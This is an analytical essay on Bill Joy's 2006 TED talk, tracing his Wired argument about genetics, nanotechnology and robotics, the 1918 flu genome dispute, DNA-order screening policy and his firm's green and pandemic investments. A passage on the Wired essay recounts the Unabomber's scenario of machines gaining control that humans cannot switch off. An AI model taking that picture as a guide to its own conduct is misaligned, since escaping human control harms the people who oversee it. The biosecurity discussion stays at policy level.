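# Bill Joy's 2006 TED talk on what worried and excited him about technology

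## From the Wired essay to the TED stage

*What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006) is a nineteen-minute talk by Bill Joy, an American computer scientist and co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He gave it in Monterey, California, at the conference of TED, which films short lectures and publishes them online. The conference ran from 22 to 25 February, and its theme was "The Future We Will Create" (TED, 2006). Al Gore spoke there on the climate, Nicholas Negroponte on the $100 laptop, and the physician Larry Brilliant on stopping outbreaks before they become pandemics. TED did not put the video of Joy's talk online until late 2008. Russell Coker noted it on 27 November in a blog post, *Bill Joy* (2008).

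Joy told his audience that new technologies, especially biological ones, were giving individuals the means to start a pandemic, and that more technology could not by itself remove the danger. The core of this argument came from his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He assumed that his listeners knew the essay.

Joy had made his name as a programmer. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the late 1970s, he did much of the work on Berkeley Unix, a version of the Bell Labs operating system that, according to the Computer History Museum, was the first to have internet networking built in. He also wrote vi, a text editor that programmers still use. In 1982 he helped start Sun, where he worked on the SPARC processor and the Java programming language, and he was its chief scientist when the essay appeared. He told Bochannek (2011), in *Oral History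 of Bill Joy*, that years of writing software that must never crash had left him always planning for extreme events. He explained the essay in the same terms, saying that technology had its own extreme events and that nobody was managing them.

### The argument of 2000

Joy traced his unease to a conversation in a hotel bar at the Telecosm technology conference in the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with the philosopher John Searle when the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate until people became robots or merged with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but he was alarmed to hear Kurzweil, whose record as an inventor he respected, describe it as a near-term possibility.

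In the talk, Joy instead begins by asking which technologies could reduce global poverty. He found that clean water had done more than antibiotics to lower death rates in the 20th century. While looking at more powerful technologies, such as genetic engineering, he grew worried about abuse. He also told Bochannek that he had found the story while working with the Aspen Institute's Global Poverty Initiative. The two accounts are compatible (a scare in 1998, an outline some time later), but the poverty version leads directly to misuse by people. Neither that version nor the rest of the talk mentions robots.

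In his Wired essay, Joy describes reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Kurzweil had given him. One passage troubled him more than any other. It describes a future in which machines do everything better than people. If people let the machines decide for themselves, society drifts into dependence on them because their decisions bring better results. Eventually those decisions become too complex for humans to follow, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If people keep control, it rests with a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. That elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or, if it were kindly, keep them healthy and occupied with about as much freedom as domestic animals.

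Readers learn only on turning the page that the author is Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Three years later, in an interview with Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Joy said he wished people reading the essay on the web could tell more easily when he was speaking and when he was quoting the Unabomber.

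Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the economic argument. In his book *Robot* he compared humans to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after the isthmus of Panama rose and let in competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax robot labour to keep humans in comfort, perhaps for a long while, but Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

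In his Wired essay, Joy warned of harm from both malice and accident. He grouped three fields as GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, and argued that they shared the danger of self-replication, the ability of an organism, machine or program to copy itself. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single replicator can become many without further effort from whoever released it. Joy knew this pattern from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down a machine or a service. An engineered organism or nanomachine would copy itself in the physical world.

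He then compared GNR with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes tended to need large-scale operations, so few besides governments could develop them. GNR technologies need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and companies, rather than government laboratories, develop them for profit. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to use them, which could lead to what he called knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

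Joy had made part of his argument before the Wired essay, in a short address to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on 2 October 1999. The address was later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). In it he warned that powerful technologies would become small, portable and usable by small groups, but he did not yet single out self-replication.

The argument fits biology better than robotics or nanotechnology. In 2000, viruses and bacteria could already copy themselves, while self-copying robots and nanomachines were only theoretical. Joy's forecast of an intelligent robot also relied on the progress of the chip industry, so it is hard to see why such a robot should need no large facilities. The biological case is the one he still pressed in 2006. In the essay he called it the White Plague, after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who, mad with grief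 at his family's murder, releases a disease that kills selectively.

In nanotechnology, Joy feared the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that could build almost any product at low cost. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation*, where he also warned that tough artificial replicators might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario that enthusiasts named "gray goo". Joy had put nanotechnology aside after physicists persuaded him that it might not work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not come by 2020.

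Joy thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030. He based the date on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He had expected the trend to end around 2010, but by 2000 he thought molecular electronics could sustain it for another 30 years, and he predicted machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. That would take twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. Doubling every two years for 30 years gives a factor of only about 33,000. The larger problem is that Joy moved quickly from computing power to intelligence, although he admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine when he designed software and microprocessors.

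Joy relied on other people's estimates of the odds of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". In a note, Joy added that Leslie's figure rises for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which holds that we should hesitate to believe that we live exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever exist. Carter's argument can only revise an existing risk estimate. Joy reports Leslie's figure without a time span, which makes it hard to use, because a 30 percent risk over a generation is far more urgent than the same risk over a thousand years. By the time of the TED conference, Joy was calmer about extinction. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that he did not believe humans would go extinct this century, though they could make "a pretty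 big mess".

### Shields, escape and relinquishment

One response to such odds is to leave Earth, and Joy considered the proposal to colonise the galaxy with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that would copy themselves as they moved from star to star. He reckoned that on Kurzweil's and Moravec's timetable, the move might be necessary by the middle of this century. But most people would stay behind, and somebody would have to take responsibility for their fate. Those who left might also take the problem with them or find later that it had followed them. The probes could add to the problem because they are themselves self-replicating machines.

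Joy was no more hopeful about defence. He began with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought the idea of a nationwide shield was nonsense. Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system to protect the whole biosphere from runaway nanomachines. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a system from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself. He then argued briefly that genetics and robotics were also too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that work on the shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat.

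This is the weakest part of the essay. A vaccine is a shield against a virus, and Joy gave no reason to think that developing vaccines is as dangerous as the diseases they prevent. He seems to have changed his mind, since by February 2006 his firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparation.

The remaining option was relinquishment, which meant deciding not to develop certain technologies or pursue certain knowledge. Joy did not want to close down whole fields. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. His model was the unilateral, unconditional American decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the United States saw that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so its own research would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. The Biological Weapons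 Convention of 1972 turned that restraint into a treaty, and a convention on chemical weapons followed in 1993.

Joy used the atomic bomb as his example of the opposite. The physicists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany's defeat removed their original reason for building it, and Joy suspected they did so mostly out of momentum. In June 1946, the United States presented a plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, but it failed. Joy wanted relinquishment of GNR technologies to come before an arms race could start.

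Joy acknowledged that work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to monitor than nuclear work. Civil and military nuclear work can be separated reasonably well, and radioactivity makes bomb tests detectable. The newer fields have no such division, and the companies working in them have secrets to protect. Joy proposed a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and with some loss of privacy. He also proposed a code of conduct for scientists modeled on the Hippocratic oath. The biological weapons regime is a weaker model than his comparison suggests, because the 1972 convention has no inspection system.

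Joy also did not say which research should stop. He told Markoff (2000), who reported the essay's publication, that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world, where the essay had placed most of the danger. He later told Reiss that including solutions would have made the essay less striking.

In a footnote to the Wired essay, Joy cited David Forrest's argument that strict liability, which makes a developer pay for any harm whether or not he was at fault, would not work for nanotechnology because no developer could cover the destruction of the biosphere. Joy took this to mean that only government regulation was left, which he did not find comforting. In the TED talk, he preferred insurance to regulators.

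### The six years between

Joy said in the talk that his friends thought these ideas were making him depressed, but he signed a contract to write a book about them anyway. He moved into a hotel in New York and filled one room with books on the plague and on nuclear bombs exploding in the city, where he would be within the blast radius. He was there on 11 September 2001 and stood in the streets with everyone else. The next morning he walked out of the city, past sanitation trucks waiting on Houston Street to clear the rubble. He told Huang that Sun had a floor in one of the buildings that fell and that a friend of his was on one of the planes. He was surprised by the time and place of the attack, but not that there was one.

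In the talk, Joy says briefly that thousands of people began writing about the subject and that he eventually gave up on his book. Interviews from the time show a more gradual retreat. In *Joy After Sun* (Joy and Schlender, 2003), he said that the 11 September attacks had overtaken his "warning book" and that he was now thinking of a prescriptive one. Later that year he told Reiss that he had two manuscripts. One was a wake-up call that nobody needed any more, and the other offered remedies, but he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him. By January 2005, *Silicon Valley Saga* (Grimes, 2005) described the book as shelved. These interviews and reports suggest that a lack of good remedies did as much as the attacks to stop the book. That makes the TED talk more ambitious than it sounds, because Joy spends more than half of it on things to do.

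He had left Sun in September 2003, after 21 years. He told Bochannek that he had done everything he wanted to do there, that he had favoured deeper layoffs after the downturn of 2000, and that he had become more interested in energy and sustainability. In January 2005 he joined Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, a venture capital firm that was one of Sun's original backers. That same year he and Kurzweil wrote a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 flu. At Kleiner Perkins he looked for inventions in which, as he put it at TED, a tenfold difference could make a thousandfold difference to the outcome. He told Bochannek that he preferred this to policy work because he was not very good at policy and found it depressing. By 2006 he had more or less stopped speaking in public about the dangers, but he returned to them in Monterey because Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked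 him to.

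## The danger: individuals with the power to start a pandemic

Joy did not present his argument in order. He described the danger in the opening minutes, turned to the inventions that excited him, and left his most contentious conclusion for the very end. Put in sequence, the argument runs like this:

1. Each scale of violence has its own restraint. A commandment forbids one person to kill another, individual liberty protects the one from the many in cities, and pacts of non-aggression largely keep the peace between nations.
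2. New technologies tend to be digital, and they put mass destruction within reach of individuals as well as states.
3. Anyone can download the gene sequences of pathogens, so a small group could cause something like a pandemic.
4. Doing one bad thing is much easier than defending against all possible bad things.
5. More technology does not solve the problem, because it only gives more people more power.
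6. Society must therefore limit individuals' access to what Joy called pandemic power, and that means limiting access to certain information.

This is an asymmetric threat, in which a person or small group can do harm out of proportion to their resources. Joy insisted that nobody should give up the rule of law to fight it, which he thought the American government was doing at the time. He believed that civilisation rested on "a bargain to not use power" and that the law held people to it.

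The history in the opening step of Joy's argument is tidy and understates his problem. Commandments and pacts have not ended murder or war. Societies survive these failures because most of them do limited damage, and police or armies can respond afterwards. A contagious virus may not leave time to respond. Joy admitted that no limitation would stop a crazy person, so he needed a restraint that almost never fails, and all his examples fail regularly. He therefore had good reason to ask for defences as well as limits.

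### What changed since the essay

In the 2006 talk, Joy did not discuss the robots from his earlier essay. He mentioned nanotechnology once as a danger, in a list of technologies whose potential for abuse worried him, and later discussed it as a source of hope. He spent several minutes on carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that are stronger than almost any other material, and he expected new materials to help supply clean water and improve fuel cells. He did not mention gray goo, and although he spoke of self-replicating technologies, "whether it be biological or other", every example he gave was biological.

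In 2005, when Joy and Kurzweil wrote about the 1918 flu, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, pointed out that a virus is a natural system of molecular machines. The institute expected their comments to apply equally well to artificial systems of this kind someday.

Joy also dropped accidents and spoke only about people who mean harm. This is a loss, since some of the sharpest criticism of the 1918 work was about the risk of an accidental escape from a laboratory.

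Joy now proposed a milder remedy than relinquishment. Research could go ahead, but society should restrict who could see some of the results. This brought him closer to Kurzweil, who had rebutted his essay in 2000. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argued that the new technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Five years later, the two men's views were close enough for them to sign an article together.

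### The 1918 influenza genome

Joy's evidence that individuals could gain the power to start a pandemic came from a single case, the 1918 flu virus. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed an estimated 50 million people, and the virus then disappeared. Jeffery Taubenberger, of the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology, found damaged remains of it in preserved lung tissue from two soldiers. Johan Hultin, a retired pathologist, supplied a third sample. He had travelled to Alaska at his own expense and, with the villagers' permission, opened a mass grave in the permafrost. According to the *New York Times* report *Experts Unlock Clues to Spread of 1918 Flu Virus* (2005), Taubenberger and his colleagues spent nearly a decade piecing the virus's genes together.

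Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then rebuilt the virus and infected mice with it. All of them died, some within three days, while mice infected with an ordinary flu strain from 1991 survived, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005). Taubenberger's analysis suggested that the 1918 virus was a bird flu that had adapted to humans without first picking up genes from human strains. His paper appeared in *Nature* on 6 October 2005 and Tumpey's in *Science* the next day. The full sequence went into GenBank, a public database.

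The review before publication was hurried. *Science* had consulted the heads of several health agencies, all of whom favoured publishing. At the last minute Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, insisted that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, examine the work too. The board approved it unanimously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* recounts two editorials that *Science* then ran. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote that the involvement of so many bodies should reassure people that the system was working. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief, weakened that reassurance by writing that, because the research was not classified, the journal could and would have published it whatever the board decided.

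Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, objected that Tumpey's team had built "perhaps the most effective bioweapons agent now known" and had given others the procedures. On 9 October Kurzweil demanded that the government take down the 1918 flu genome. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), he proposed sharing it only with scientists who had passed a security investigation, with criminal penalties for disclosure. He also wanted Congress to ban such data from public government websites.

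*A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005) followed in the *New York Times* on 17 October. It called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and described the genome as essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction. Kurzweil and Joy thought this design more dangerous than that of an atomic bomb because a virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium and could kill tens of millions of people, against perhaps one million for a bomb in a modern city. They wanted journals to print specific insights, such as the role of a key mutation, without the full sequence, which vetted scientists could still obtain. They also asked for international agreements on publication and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences, but no longer proposed criminal penalties. They conceded that recalling the genome would be like getting horses back into the barn.

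The argument about materials repeats the essay's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, but the rebuilding of the virus only partly supports it. Specialists rebuilt the virus in a high-security government laboratory. Kurzweil and Joy themselves wrote that making it from scratch would be difficult, though far from impossible. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) says people in the field had always considered the task daunting. Even with money and trained scientists, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts at biological attack in the 1990s.

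Their death toll also assumes that the world was as vulnerable in 2005 as in 1918. The *American Scientist* essay argues that the 1918 strain would probably not cause a pandemic today, because people have been exposed to related viruses, health services give hundreds of millions of flu vaccinations a year, and antibiotics treat the secondary infections that killed many patients then. This weakens the example more than the argument, since a pathogen to which nobody had immunity could still cause a pandemic.

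The official defence came from Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and Julie Gerberding, director of the CDC. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) said that the work would help scientists watch for dangerous changes in H5N1 and might reveal targets for drugs and vaccines. H5N1, a bird flu, had by then infected at least 116 people in Asia and killed 60. They thought a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible and counterproductive, and noted that anyone with the will and means could already use the techniques, a point Joy could have used to support his own argument. They considered the benefits certain and said they far outweighed the theoretical risks, although most of the benefits were also still theoretical in October 2005.

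Three days after the newspaper article, the CDC added the 1918 virus to its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that fall under special handling rules. A spokesman told CIDRAP News that anyone working with the virus would need a background check. The United States still left the virus's sequence open to everyone.

In his best-remembered line about the case, Joy told his audience he had seen "in a science magazine" that the 1918 flu was too dangerous to send by FedEx, so laboratories should reconstruct it themselves. The magazine is identified as *Science* in Huang's interview, but the more likely source is *Nature*, which ran a news story and an editorial on sharing the virus in November 2005. *FedEx to deliver flu virus?* (Cohen, 2005) cites a virologist who told *Nature* that laboratories customarily send agents such as Ebola by commercial carriers, including FedEx. According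 to the editorial, which CIDRAP News summarises in *CDC* (2005), laboratories could rebuild the virus from the published sequence. This would remove the risk of mailing it but not the risk of an escape.

Joy turned that observation into advice and left out the warning about escapes. Gerberding also denied that the CDC had any plans to send the virus out. But Joy's underlying point still holds, because a Canadian government laboratory was already planning to make its own copy. An expert laboratory could use the published sequence instead of receiving a shipment, though this doesn't show that an individual with a grudge and an internet connection could do the same.

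### Attack, defence and the cost of 11 September

Joy's claim that attack is easier than defence is most convincing when each pathogen needs its own vaccine or drug, but disease surveillance and well-prepared hospitals help against almost any outbreak, including a natural one. He also exaggerated the threat when he said a pandemic kills about 1,000 times as many people as a normal flu season. Fauci and Gerberding put the death rates of 1918, the worst flu pandemic in modern history, at about 50 times those of seasonal flu.

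Joy gave Huang a more speculative reason for doubting defence. Asked what question he would put to a god of technology, he said that a perfect immune system seemed to be a disadvantage, because a perfectly immune creature would escape the selective pressure that drives evolution. If society likewise has to stay vulnerable to evolve, people who abuse biotechnology will keep an advantage over the defenders. Joy wanted to know whether this was true because he thought it would prove the case for limiting information. Even if true, it would be weak support for that case, because vaccines can stop an epidemic without being perfect, and natural selection in humans works over many generations, while a pandemic can spread in months.

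Joy did not expect extinction this century, but he thought people would have to live through a pandemic to understand the threat. He was unsure whether this would happen before they unleashed the technology.

Joy used the attacks of 11 September to show how great an advantage attackers had. He said that a million-dollar act had caused a billion dollars of damage and led to a trillion-dollar response, which was largely ineffective and had almost certainly made the problem worse.

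Published figures for 9/11 give different proportions between the cost of the attack, the damage and the cost of the response. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report estimated that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. Jason Bram, James Orr and Carol Rapaport of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2002 that New York City lost $33 billion to $36 billion. In 2021, the Costs of War project at Brown University put the cost of the response at about $8 trillion, including the war in Iraq and future care for veterans.

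| | Joy's figures | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | $1 million | $0.4–0.5 million |
| Damage | $1 billion | $33–36 billion |
| Response | $1 trillion | about $8 trillion |
| Damage per dollar of attack | $1,000 | $66,000–90,000 |
| Response per dollar of damage | $1,000 | about $220–240 |
| Response per dollar of attack | $1 million | $16–20 million |

Joy was therefore too cautious about the whole chain and wrong by a factor of more than 30 about the damage. His trillion-dollar figure was still a forecast when he gave it. The Congressional Research Service counted less than half a trillion dollars of war funding by the autumn of 2006. But Linda Bilmes and Joseph Stiglitz had estimated that January that the Iraq war alone would cost the economy between one and two trillion.

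The bigger problem is that the ratio includes trillions of dollars that the government spent badly, which the hijackers could not force it to do. Joy first presented the calculation as a criticism of American policy, and it works as one, but it does not support his later claim in the talk that defenders face a "million-to-one disadvantage". It also does not show what digital technology adds to the danger. Joy told Huang that 11 September was a collision of early 20th-century technologies, the aeroplane and the skyscraper.

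Joy's claim that more technology only empowers more people should also be read with care. Taken literally, it would count against the vaccines and antivirals his own firm was about to invest in. A better version appears in the interview, where the concern is that the tools scientists develop to treat AIDS or find broad cures could also serve people of bad intent. Better defences can reduce the damage from an attack without reducing the number of people able to carry one out. That supports his view that technology needs policy alongside it, but it does not make new technology useless.

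### Limits on information and on DNA orders

Even if all this is right, a government could try to limit something other than information, since making a virus also takes materials, equipment and skill. Information is in one respect the least promising thing to limit because, as Joy had written in 2000, ideas "can be freely copied", and they can't be taken back once they are released.

The approach he and Kurzweil favoured was tested in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each produced bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the biosecurity advisory board recommended that their papers be published without critical details. *Science* and *Nature* agreed only on condition that officials find a way to share those details with people who needed them. In March 2012 officials told the board that selective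 sharing was not feasible and that removing the details would trigger export controls. The board then had to choose between full publication and none, and it backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by a split vote.

The dispute was over a small number of mutations. Kurzweil and Joy had given a key mutation as an example of what journals could safely publish while withholding the full genome, so their distinction between an insight and a recipe had failed within seven years. Their plan to share the rest with vetted scientists had also failed, because no system existed for doing so.

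Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta before the board took it up, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The American Scientist essay argues against secrecy on the grounds that such findings always travel through conferences, e-mail and laboratory gossip, that flu viruses constantly generate similar mutations in nature, and that an epidemic depends on immunity and living conditions as well as on genes. It accepts that withholding a paper slows the spread of its contents. Such a delay may be of some use against a lone attacker. A harder objection to secrecy is that one country's rules don't bind scientists elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists notes that standards differ between countries and that the only international agreement on biological research, the Biological Weapons Convention, deals only with weapons development.

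The published genome of the 1918 flu virus was never withdrawn. Experts are still proposing ways to govern biological data. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes one set of recommendations on governing such data and another on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening has moved further than data governance. A supplier checks the order and the customer's identity before shipping. The published sequence stays public, but screening controls a material that someone would need to use it.

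For years American suppliers screened DNA orders voluntarily. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties, partly out of concern that artificial intelligence would make dangerous pathogens easier to create. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaches the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

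It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and this gap matters if the fear is a lone attacker. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening, and NTI wants legislators to merge them into one law that covers every supplier and would be harder for a later president to undo. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American conditions on market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

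*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that biosecurity specialists cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the standards institute responsible for it would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make DNA harder to misuse and hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for any pandemic, natural or man-made.

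In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate researchers still get their DNA cheaply and easily. They also want governments and companies to limit what they disclose, so that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This restriction on information is far narrower than the one Joy asked for in Monterey.

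## The remedies: investment, insurance and liability

Joy spent much more of his talk on the inventions he was looking for at Kleiner Perkins than on limits on information. He wanted cheap computers, new materials and defences against pandemics, and he made predictions about all three, most of which can now be checked. He then said that even success would not remove the danger, and proposed making people insure against the catastrophes they might cause and holding them legally liable.

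### Cheap computers

Joy expected a computer that cost $1,000 in 2006 to cost $10 in 2020. The most advanced transistors of the day measured 65 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and he was confident that they would shrink to about 10. He thought this would make chips about 100 times as capable.

Smaller transistors alone would not produce the improvement Joy forecast. Making transistors 6.5 times smaller in each direction fits 6.5 squared, or about 42, times as many on a flat chip of the same area. In earlier decades, the remaining factor of 2.4 would have come from speed, because smaller transistors also switched faster, but by 2006 heat was keeping manufacturers from raising clock speeds much further. Even so, the forecast was not far off. Apple's M1 of 2020 had 16 billion transistors, 55 times as many as Intel's Core 2 Duo of 2006, which had 291 million on a slightly larger chip.

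The price forecast was less accurate because a computer needs other parts besides its chip. Russell Coker made this objection in his 2008 blog post *Bill Joy*. He could imagine a $2 processor replacing an $800 one by 2020, but not a decent keyboard at a similar price, and he thought safety rules would keep the cost of the power supply at a good portion of $10.

The Raspberry Pi, a British line of very cheap computers, shows how right he was. In 2020, $10 bought a Pi Zero W, a bare circuit board with a single processor core and half a gigabyte of memory, much weaker than a $1,000 PC from 2006. A Pi 4 with four cores and two gigabytes came closer and cost $35. Neither price included a keyboard, a screen or a power supply. In November 2020 the makers began selling a four-gigabyte Pi 4 built into a keyboard for $70, $15 more than the equivalent bare board. The keyboard and case added more to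 the price than Joy had allowed for the whole machine. Coker had also predicted that by 2015 a good keyboard would cost more than a low-end computer unit, and the first Pi Zero went on sale in November of that year for $5.

Joy wanted cheap computers for education, which he called "a great force for peace", but he warned that hardware was the easy part and that good educational software might not follow. Later evidence from Peru supports his caution. In *Technology and Child Development* (2012), Julián Cristia and colleagues at the Inter-American Development Bank studied 319 rural primary schools, some of which had received laptops from Nicholas Negroponte's project. They found no effect on test scores in mathematics or language after 15 months.

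### New materials and green technology

Joy expected the world's urban population to grow from two billion to six billion this century, and all these people would need clean water, energy and transport. He thought new materials would do for the environment what Moore's law had done for computing, by making green products so profitable that businesses would bring them to market without being told to.

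Carbon nanotubes were his main example. He said that a fabric made of them would be 30 times stronger than Kevlar, and that a nanotube could carry 1,000 times as much current as a piece of metal. Such figures describe single tubes or perfect structures, and it has been difficult to keep these properties in pieces large enough to use. *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes* (Goerzen, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) puts the share retained in well-aligned, tightly packed material at roughly 10 to 20 percent. According to IDTechEx's *Carbon Nanotubes 2025-2035*, manufacturers expanded too early, and several left the business after 2011.

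Factories can now make more than 5,000 tons of nanotubes a year. Much of the demand comes from makers of lithium-ion batteries, who add nanotubes to electrodes to help current flow. Goerzen and colleagues report that this cuts the internal resistance of electric-car battery cathodes by up to 20 percent. Nanotubes are therefore used in green transport, but as an additive that improves an existing product.

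Kleiner Perkins had set aside $100 million for green technology and doubled that within seven months. Some of its choices were only loosely green. CNNMoney (2007) reported that the firm was also backing Terralliance, which had a method for finding fossil fuels, and GloriOil, which used microbes to get more oil out of old wells. The larger failures were in manufacturing. The solar-panel maker Miasole raised at least $494 million and sold for a reported $30 million, according to Financial Advisor. The electric-car maker Fisker collapsed. The firm did much better with Nest, a thermostat maker that relied more on software than on any new material and that Google bought for $3.2 billion.

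Kleiner Perkins left Joy out of its 15th fund as it moved away from green investing. Fehrenbacher (2015) suspected in *Kleiner trial suggests that cleantech wasn't the real problem* that bad management at the firm was more to blame than the sector. Management may explain Kleiner's loss on Fisker, but other investors lost money too. Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues (2017) found in *Venture Capital and Cleantech* that venture capitalists put more than $25 billion into clean-technology start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half.

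The losses were worst where Joy had been most hopeful. Companies developing solar panels, batteries, biofuels and other new energy materials and processes lost over 80 percent of the initial capital, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech* (2016), a summary of the same research. Many needed expensive factories and more than five years of development, and few large energy companies wanted to buy the companies. Medical start-ups can be just as expensive, but they were twice as likely to find a buyer.

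John Doerr, the partner who led Kleiner's move into green technology, later gave a more favorable account. In *John Doerr*, an excerpt from his book on climate change, Doerr (2021) conceded that many of the ventures had failed but valued the firm's $1 billion of green investments at $3 billion. Tripling money over 12 to 15 years is a return of about 8 to 10 percent a year, which is modest for so much risk. Doerr also pointed out that solar and wind power had become 90 percent cheaper in 15 years. Joy was right that green technology could be profitable, but most of the fall in solar prices came from mass-producing ordinary silicon panels.

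### The pandemic fund

The third area was closest to Joy's fears. On 16 February 2006, a week before the conference, Kleiner Perkins announced its $200 million Pandemic and Bio Defense Fund. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) called it the first venture fund of its kind. Joy said the fund grew out of the article he and Kurzweil had written on the 1918 flu genome, which alarmed his partners enough that they looked at how well the world had prepared.

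They found about ten gaps. Governments were stockpiling one antiviral drug, Tamiflu, and flu viruses could become resistant to it, so doctors needed several drugs to use together. Joy also wanted better surveillance, rapid tests for newly identified strains, and vaccines that worked against many strains and could be made quickly. He hoped to help bring ten projects to market within a couple of years.

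He justified the effort by claiming that a pandemic is 1,000 times as deadly as a normal flu season. According to his own firm's press release, ordinary flu killed half a million people a year worldwide, so a pandemic that deadly would kill 500 million, or one in 13 people alive in 2006. No modern pandemic has come near that. The table uses the usual estimates for the flu pandemics and the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths for COVID-19.

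| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Multiple of a normal flu year |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1919 | 50 million | 100 |
| 1957–1958 | 1.1 million | 2 |
| 1968 | 1 million | 2 |
| 2009 | 150,000–575,000 | 0.3–1.2 |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | 30 |

Scaled to the 2006 population, the 1918 toll would be about 180 million deaths, still only 360 times the toll of a normal flu year. Joy did not need the exaggeration, since COVID-19 did trillions of dollars of damage with a death toll 30 times that of a normal flu year.

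One reader of Techdirt's *Kleiner Perkins Sees Profits In Pandemics?* (2006) pointed out an awkward problem with the business model of a fund like this. Without a pandemic the investments lose value, and with one the economy may collapse and wipe out the profits. The first of these problems appeared in the fund's first year. *Kleiner Perkins' risky bet on bird flu* (Smith, 2007) reported that shares in BioCryst, the fund's first investment, which was developing a flu drug called peramivir, fell 30 percent in 2006. They kept falling the next year even after the company won a $102 million government contract.

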